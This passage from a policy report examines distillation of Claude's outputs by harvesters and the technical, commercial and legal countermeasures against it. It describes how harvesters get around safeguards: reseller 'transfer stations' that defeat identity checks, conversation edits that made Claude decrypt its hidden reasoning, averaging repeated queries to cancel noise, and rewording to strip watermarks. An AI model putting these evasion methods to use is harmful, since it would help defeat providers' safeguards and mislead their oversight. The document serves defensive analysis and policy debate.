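A single cloud company could have records of both the purchase and the training. If a customer buys 80 billion tokens of Claude's answers through a cloud company's model service, then rents 758 H100s from the same company for 16 hours, the company knows how many tokens the customer bought and how many chip-hours it used. This case avoids what Ansari considers the main limitation of rental records, which is that each provider sees only its own customers.

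The company could also check whether the two amounts are consistent. If the customer trained once on all the text, dividing the operations by six times the number of tokens gives the student's number of active parameters. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, the result is 37 billion, which would match a known model. But if the company does not know the chips' utilisation, it could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60%, and the student could have between 18 and 56 billion active parameters, a range that includes many models. The customer may also have used Claude in a customer-service product and the chips for something unrelated.

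The combined record would therefore justify questioning the customer but not prove anything. Stronger evidence would require reading the answers and comparing them with the training files, and cloud companies' privacy commitments restrict both.

Whether the company may lawfully combine even the billing records depends on its contracts and the customer's location. For American business customers, it probably may, unless the contract forbids it. American law has no general ban on a company comparing its own accounts for two services, and investigating a suspected violation of its terms is an ordinary reason to do so. Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model developers, but that promise alone does not stop it from comparing token counts with chip-hours internally. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this.

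European data-protection law is stricter when the records concern identifiable people. A company that collected such records for billing generally needs a compatible purpose or a separate legal basis to use them for something else. Investigating one suspicious account would be easier to justify than searching every customer's records for signs of distillation.

Sharing the result raises more difficulties than producing it. The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, generally bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. It has exceptions for consent, emergencies and protecting the company's own rights or property. The ban on sharing account-level records covers only disclosure to the government, so the law would make it easier to share them with Anthropic, but the customer's contract might forbid it.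 Congress could settle both questions by requiring cloud companies to make the comparison and report matches. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 licence rule requires this.

Anthropic already gives cloud providers technical indicators of harvesting. A cloud company that receives the details of a suspect account could check whether the same customer also rents its chips, without searching everyone's records. IAPS proposes a permanent, confidential channel for such exchanges, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and open to smaller cloud platforms and resellers.

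The comparison works only if the customer uses the same identity for both services. The company would not match a harvester that buys answers through a reseller's accounts and rents chips in its own name, unless it checked who was behind the reseller. If the harvester rents chips from another company, the two companies would have to exchange records, and Egan and Heim's antitrust concerns about such exchanges would apply.

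## Measures at the model interface

A model provider sees the queries that reach its API and decides what to send back. While harvesting is still under way, it can refuse a customer, limit how much an account buys, withhold part of an answer or alter the text. Governments can forbid a provider to serve particular customers, or they can punish harvesters afterwards.

### Identity checks and volume limits

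A model provider can verify who is behind an account before answering queries, using an identity check like those proposed for chip rental. None of the American rules described so far clearly requires this, so each provider decides how strict to be. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups after the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, because harvesters had most often exploited those routes. Honest academics and small companies use the same routes, so they bear much of the burden.

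A harvester can avoid the check by buying access to an account that somebody else opened. CNAS describes a mature market of "transfer stations", which resell access to American models in China. Free software lets an operator pool many accounts, spread queries among them and bill its own customers. Rented servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore, hide where the queries come from. Shops on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu sell the access. The leading seller of Claude access had completed over 50,000 transactions. One operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" for closed accounts among its ordinary expenses.

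Routing services such as OpenRouter know which customer sent a query but have no obligation to tell the model provider. OpenRouter offers a setting that sends queries only to models whose developers permit distillation. Customers have to switch it on, so it helps those who want to follow the rules but doesn't stop others from distilling models without permission.

Volume limits cap the number of queries or tokens that one account can use. A cap low enough to hinder a harvester can also disrupt ordinary work. The accounts in Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 26 queries a day. Under a cap of 20, the same 640,000 daily queries would have required 32,000 accounts instead of 25,000, and many office workers would have run out of queries by mid-afternoon. A provider needs both caps and identity checks, because a harvester can get around a cap if new accounts are cheap, and can pass an identity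 check once and then buy unlimited answers if there is no cap. The best public evidence on either measure is in figures Anthropic published in October 2026, which cover several measures at once.

### Hidden reasoning

Providers usually hide a model's full reasoning trace and return only a summary. Anthropic also sends API customers the full trace, encrypted in what it calls a thinking block. The customer's software cannot read the block but returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

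Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains how harvesters got around the encryption. By changing earlier parts of a conversation, a customer could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The API now checks that each encrypted reasoning block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages as when Claude produced it. If anything differs, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed.

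On several recent models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account. A harvester that loses an account therefore cannot move its saved reasoning to a new one. The rule also helps protect privacy, because a block may contain private details that a person sharing a transcript cannot see.

Anthropic first applied the consistency check to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw most of the abuse. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. It also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic may see little of that traffic, so it helps that the check is automatic and does not rely on staff noticing a suspicious pattern.

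This creates extra work for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task, and all of these edits can now cause errors. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits. Removing the blocks avoids the errors but can make Claude write many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a summary can make an answer harder to check by introducing false statements and obscuring important steps.

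A summary may also reveal much of what a harvester wants. In the experiments by Griot and colleagues described earlier, reasoning cut to 14% of its length kept 45 to 84% of the improvement that full reasoning gave over answers alone. However, they shortened the traces to train students, whereas a provider can write summaries that leave out the most instructive steps.

### Anthropic's October 2026 safeguards

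On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the reasoning data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that harvesters were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

Besides the rules on thinking blocks, the second of the three main measures is a pair of classifiers meant to detect direct or indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, says that Anthropic had internal and external teams attack these filters and then closed the gaps they found. Anthropic considers the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and puts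 its false-positive rate below 0.1%.

The third measure is faster enforcement against accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* also mentions usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The charges began on 24 September and make repeated attempts expensive for a harvester.

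Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that they can also affect innocent customers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a company that sends 200,000 legitimate requests a day could have 200 of them blocked and be billed for some. Anthropic loses revenue too, as it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, each trillion would have brought in $15 million.

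The reduction is the best reported result for any measure in use, but Anthropic measured it itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek notes that the reduction does not show whether harvesters gave up or moved to other providers. The reports about Moonshot described earlier suggest that at least one company moved. A count of reasoning tokens also leaves out harvesters who collect only finished answers or records of an agent's actions, and a student model can learn from both. The main outside sign that the safeguards work is the delay to Z.AI's next model, which an anonymous source partly attributed to American developers' defences.

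Even a 99% cut in exchanges might leave a useful dataset. One per cent of Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges is 288,000, about as many examples as Griot and colleagues used for each of their student models. Such a cut would better protect abilities that require many varied answers to copy. According to Clubic, Anthropic does not know how long its defences will work against new techniques.

### Altered outputs

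A provider can also keep selling answers to a suspected harvester but make them worse for training. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, dates from 2025 and changes the probabilities from which a model picks each token. The provider uses a small stand-in for the harvester's student model to estimate which tokens would increase a student's errors, and the provider's own model, the teacher, then picks those tokens more often. A single setting controls how strong the effect is.

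Libon and colleagues report that, in the original tests on grade-school mathematics, the method reduced a student's accuracy by about 40% while the teacher's accuracy fell by 20%. Few customers would accept such a large drop in the teacher's accuracy. Hartman and colleagues also found that the altered text can contain ungrammatical passages, nonsensical words and loops of repeated tokens, which a harvester can filter out.

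Hartman and colleagues propose editing the reasoning trace after the model has finished its answer. Their method identifies "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, by measuring how much the model attends to each sentence several steps later. It then deletes a limited number of them, starting with statements of doubt, plans and self-checks, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and leaves the final answer unchanged.

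The method assumes that a student learns to rely on the same sentences as its teacher. To test this, Hartman and colleagues compared how two models ranked the sentences in 128 mathematics traces by influence. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.70 before the student trained on the teacher's traces to 0.78 afterwards. Students with 1 to 3 billion parameters consistently learned less from the edited traces on three sets of test questions.

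The deletions also remove the sentences that show where the model was unsure. This makes an answer harder to check, though not as hard as hiding the whole trace would.

Some APIs return a numerical score for each possible answer. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to these scores, but only for accounts the provider suspects. It calculates how much noise is needed to reduce a given model's accuracy to a chosen level. Across more than 30 combinations of models and datasets, the resulting accuracy was within about 1% of the target on average.

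A harvester can try to cancel the noise by asking the same question several times and averaging the scores. If the noise has variance σ², the average of M scores has noise variance σ² ÷ M, so cutting the variance to a ninth takes nine queries per question. The provider can block this by adding the same noise to the scores each time a question is repeated. But adding noise protects only scores, not written answers.

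Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag accounts more freely if a mistaken flag leads to slightly worse results instead of a ban. They underestimate how much customers dislike hidden changes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to quietly degrade answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing leading language models. Its stated reason, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was concern about speeding up AI development in general. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* lists distillation as a separate category among the safeguards announced at launch.

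Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their measurements of the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". A day after the launch, Anthropic said it would instead openly pass such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It apologised for making "the wrong trade-off", The Next Web (2026) reports, but kept the restriction.

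Other alterations have been harder to notice. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which revealed that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions could learn about tools that do not exist.

### How researchers test altered outputs

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon and colleagues argue that most of these results show little because the tests assume a weak opponent, one who asks each question once and trains on every answer unchanged. Companies that run thousands of accounts and switch to a new model within a day are unlikely to be so passive.

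Libon and colleagues describe a harvester by three properties. The query budget is the total number of requests it can send, and the data budget is the number of different questions it has. The interface profile covers what the API lets a customer control and what it returns, such as reasoning or probabilities. A harvester with 5,000 questions and a budget of 10,000 queries can ask again whenever an answer looks wrong, which the usual tests do not allow.

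They then retested antidistillation sampling with the original models and data. Simple automatic cleaning of the training text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra queries. With twice as many queries as questions, the three mildest settings had almost no effect. When the harvester had one more minor control over the request and could send enough queries, the student recovered almost fully at every setting that kept the teacher reasonably accurate. Some commercial APIs offer that control, but Anthropic has removed it from its recent models.

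It is fair to assume the extra queries, because a defence that spoils answers also makes honest customers ask again. If customers need two attempts on average to get a correct answer, a provider cannot limit harvesters to one attempt without making its product nearly useless. Libon and colleagues therefore suggest giving the test harvester at least as many queries as a legitimate customer would need. This budget grows with the strength of the alteration.

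Their experiment covers one defence, one kind of question and a student with 3 billion parameters, so other defences may work better. Hartman and colleagues mention a newer defence that links the randomness in answers to similar questions from different accounts, which should make extra accounts less useful. But Allouah and colleagues also found that such defences worked much less well against a student that gave more weight to the most instructive traces, and Javaheri and colleagues state their conclusion in their title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*.

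Libon and colleagues think a poorly tested defence can be worse than none, because a company or regulator that relies on it may stop looking for a better one. They want developers to state which harvester they tested against and to repeat the test whenever the API changes.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that makes the text recognisable later. It does not stop a student model from learning from the text. In a well-known scheme from 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two groups before each new token, then slightly raises the probability of one group. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured group.

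If the groups are equally large, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 from the favoured group, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1.

A text with 140 such tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts. For honest users, the choice of words is slightly distorted. This distortion matters most in code and mathematics, where often only one token is correct, and a provider that avoids changing those tokens gets a weaker signal.

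Libon and colleagues describe watermarks as a way to identify distilled content after the fact. A watermark could identify the teacher model, which is missing from a compute provider's report. If a student model picks up the watermark during training, an investigator could look for it in the student's answers, and anyone can query the many Chinese models with downloadable weights.

The pattern would not show how the developer got the text, any more than a model's claim to be Claude does. A developer can also weaken the pattern by having another model reword the answers. *TraceForge* used this kind of rewording on reasoning, though for other purposes. Libon and colleagues say that watermark tests should assume that the harvester is trying to avoid detection.

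### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

Providers adopt these technical measures voluntarily. The American government has so far concentrated on helping them and threatening the harvesters. The White House memorandum quoted earlier on the performance of distilled models is National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which the Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on 23 April 2026. According to CNAS, it found that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. In it, the government promised to share information with American AI companies, help them defend themselves and hold the foreign companies accountable. These commitments do not oblige providers to check their customers.

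A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" by listing unauthorised ways of gaining access to a model, and an "entity of concern" as one linked to a country of concern. The State Department would regularly assess such attacks and publish a list of the entities behind them. An interagency committee would have to decide whether to add each one to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that can receive controlled American goods only under licence. The bill also authorises sanctions that freeze a company's assets.

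The bill had not advanced beyond the committee vote when CNAS urged Congress to pass it in June. None of these provisions requires a model provider or a cloud reseller to identify its customers or report harvesting. They apply once the government has identified a culprit, and much of the evidence needed to identify one would have to come from the providers' records.

### Sharing information among competitors

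OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can share some of that evidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This helps against harvesters that spread their queries over several companies. CNAS says the forum has begun to enable such exchanges. CNAS also wants the forum to admit xAI, which was not a member in June, and to include routing services such as OpenRouter in the exchanges.

Competition law is an obstacle here, as it is for cloud companies that want to compare customer records. CNAS points to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress followed with an antitrust exemption in 2015. But harvesters use ordinary accounts, not malicious software, so it is uncertain whether the statement or the exemption covers sharing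 information about them. CNAS asks the two agencies for similar guidance on distillation.

The Stored Communications Act also makes sharing customers' prompts riskier than sharing network addresses or patterns of use. CNAS suggests exchanging hashes of the prompts, which are short codes computed from the text. If two companies hold the same hash, they have probably received the same prompt. Technology companies already use hashes to recognise terrorist material without sending each other the files.

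An ordinary hash changes completely if a single word changes. The prompts Anthropic found suspicious came in thousands of variations, so the companies would need hashes that stay similar when texts are similar. Such hashes reveal more about what a customer wrote, which weakens the privacy argument for hashing.

### The CNAS and IAPS proposals

IAPS and CNAS both believe that providers cannot stop harvesting alone, but they would start with different targets. In its April 2026 memo, IAPS asks the government to consider putting the accused AI developers on the Entity List. CNAS, writing in June, would first list the foreign resellers and routing services that carry the queries. Listing a reseller has limited effect if it can reopen under another name, so CNAS also wants providers to look closely at new companies that share servers, staff or payment channels with a listed one.

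The Entity List was designed to restrict goods, software and technology. Listing a developer could cut off its supply of chips, but CNAS notes that the Commerce Department did not treat API answers as a controlled item, so an American provider might still be allowed to serve a listed company.

IAPS proposes going further by using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. This law requires the President to impose at least five of twelve sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. It also covers those who significantly support the theft, which could include resellers. The government first used the law in February 2026.

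IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's abilities as a trade secret would be a new interpretation. The argument looks hard to make for ordinary answers, which the provider sells to anyone. It is probably easier to make for reasoning the provider has encrypted, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

CNAS prefers an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The order could bar American cloud companies and model providers from serving designated developers. Resellers would face full financial sanctions from the start, while the developers would face them only if they continued harvesting after a warning.

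Such an order would bind the companies that serve models, including clouds that resell them. Like the 2026 licence rule, it would be limited because a provider can refuse only the customers it recognises. But a legal penalty for serving a designated company could give cloud resellers a stronger reason to check who their customers are, since they lose less than developers do when a competitor copies a model.

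For prevention, CNAS wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to publish good practice on customer verification and rate limits. It also wants the National Security Agency to tell companies who is behind suspicious accounts. IAPS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to explore minimum standards for access controls, monitoring and response. CNAS supports the Remote Access Security Act because it would let the Commerce Department regulate access through APIs. The table includes the Act and these proposals.

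| Measure | Status | Who would have to act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Issued in April 2026 | Federal agencies | During and after harvesting |
| H.R. 8283 | Approved in committee in April 2026 | Federal agencies, then companies that deal with anyone they penalise | After the government names a harvester |
| Entity List | Proposed for harvesters and resellers | Sellers of chips and other controlled goods | After listing |
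| Trade-secret sanctions | Existing law, proposed for harvesters | The President, then companies that deal with a sanctioned party | After a theft |
| Emergency order | Proposed | Model providers, cloud companies and resellers | Before serving a designated customer |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026 | Model providers and cloud companies, if Commerce writes rules | Before access |
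| Federal standards | Proposed | Companies that choose to follow them | Before and during harvesting |

The proposals also express different levels of certainty. IAPS mentions disagreement about how much distillation helps and justifies action as a precaution, and its memo often uses tentative verbs such as "consider" and "explore". CNAS considers the existing evidence sufficient. The case for better checks and information sharing holds whichever is right, because those measures impose little burden. Cutting off a large foreign company from the American financial system needs stronger evidence, especially while the accusers keep most of their evidence private.

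### The June 2026 export-control order

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 showed that the government could restrict access to a running model under its existing powers. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain that the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. They attribute the order to concern about the models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, not to distillation.

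Anthropic could not quickly distinguish foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. According to a notice written for Claude and quoted in Willison (2026), Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The government forced a model provider to stop serving customers worldwide within three days of the models' release. For 19 days nobody could use the models through Anthropic's API, either to harvest their answers or for any other purpose. The order named two models and one company, set no threshold, required no regular reports and gave the government no record of who had bought answers or what they did with them.

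It also exposed a practical problem with any rule that depends on a customer's nationality. A provider can cut off some customers and keep serving the rest only if it has verified them. Otherwise, it must either break the rule or close the service. Identity checks might have kept American customers connected in June, but they would not have identified a harvester using an American's account.

### Objections to regulating distillation

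A law against distillation would forbid a common and often lawful technique. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models for release. This objection applies less to a law against deceptive access. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had complained about fraudulent accounts and violations of its terms and regional restrictions, as well as about distillation.

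The definitions differ in whom they cover. CNAS limits "adversarial distillation" to extraction at scale, through unauthorised access, for the benefit of a foreign adversary. This would exclude an American start-up that harvested Claude's answers through fake accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's definition could include the start-up, because it covers malicious extraction that copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, regardless of the harvester's nationality.

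CNAS points out that using false credentials may already be a crime under American wire fraud and computer misuse laws. These laws are hard to enforce abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. New sanctions could put pressure on people whom American courts cannot easily reach, though they would not change whether the conduct is illegal.

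Stricter identity checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. Academics who distil commercial models for research may have to prove who they are and what they are working on, and the provider then holds a record linking their names to their prompts. People who cannot pass the checks may turn to resellers, where their privacy is worse. CNAS reports that major transfer stations send traffic through Chinese state-linked telecom companies, which Chinese law requires to cooperate with the security services. These burdens are a good reason for providers to ask for documents only from customers who buy unusually large amounts or whose accounts show other warning signs, even though a harvester can split its purchases to look like a small customer.

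Measures against harvesting also protect leading developers from competition. A government that enforced these developers' ban on using outputs to build competing models would be serving their commercial interests. Legal limits on distillation could make it harder for rivals to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that the leading laboratories had "no moat" to prevent this.

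The risk from wrongly flagging an account is greatest when competitors share lists of suspicious accounts. A start-up that one company wrongly flags could lose access to several leading models at once without learning why. CNAS proposes excluding legitimate users' personal details and unrelated commercial information from the exchange. This would help protect privacy, but the start-up would still need an explanation and a way to appeal.

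Openly released models limit what any of these measures can achieve, because anyone can distil such models without an API. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled a closed model's abilities into its own model, others can distil those abilities from that model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft themselves host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Abilities taken from a closed model can therefore spread to many companies that never query it.

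Controlling access to closed models still has some value as long as they are better than open ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 software weaknesses, while the best closed models, with safeguards switched off, did so on about 20. By October, Z.AI had developed GLM-5.3. The Tribune says a US government centre rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, able to build complete exploits. Anthropic says Z.AI extracted some of those abilities from American models. Other developers can now distil those abilities from GLM-5.3 without opening an account.
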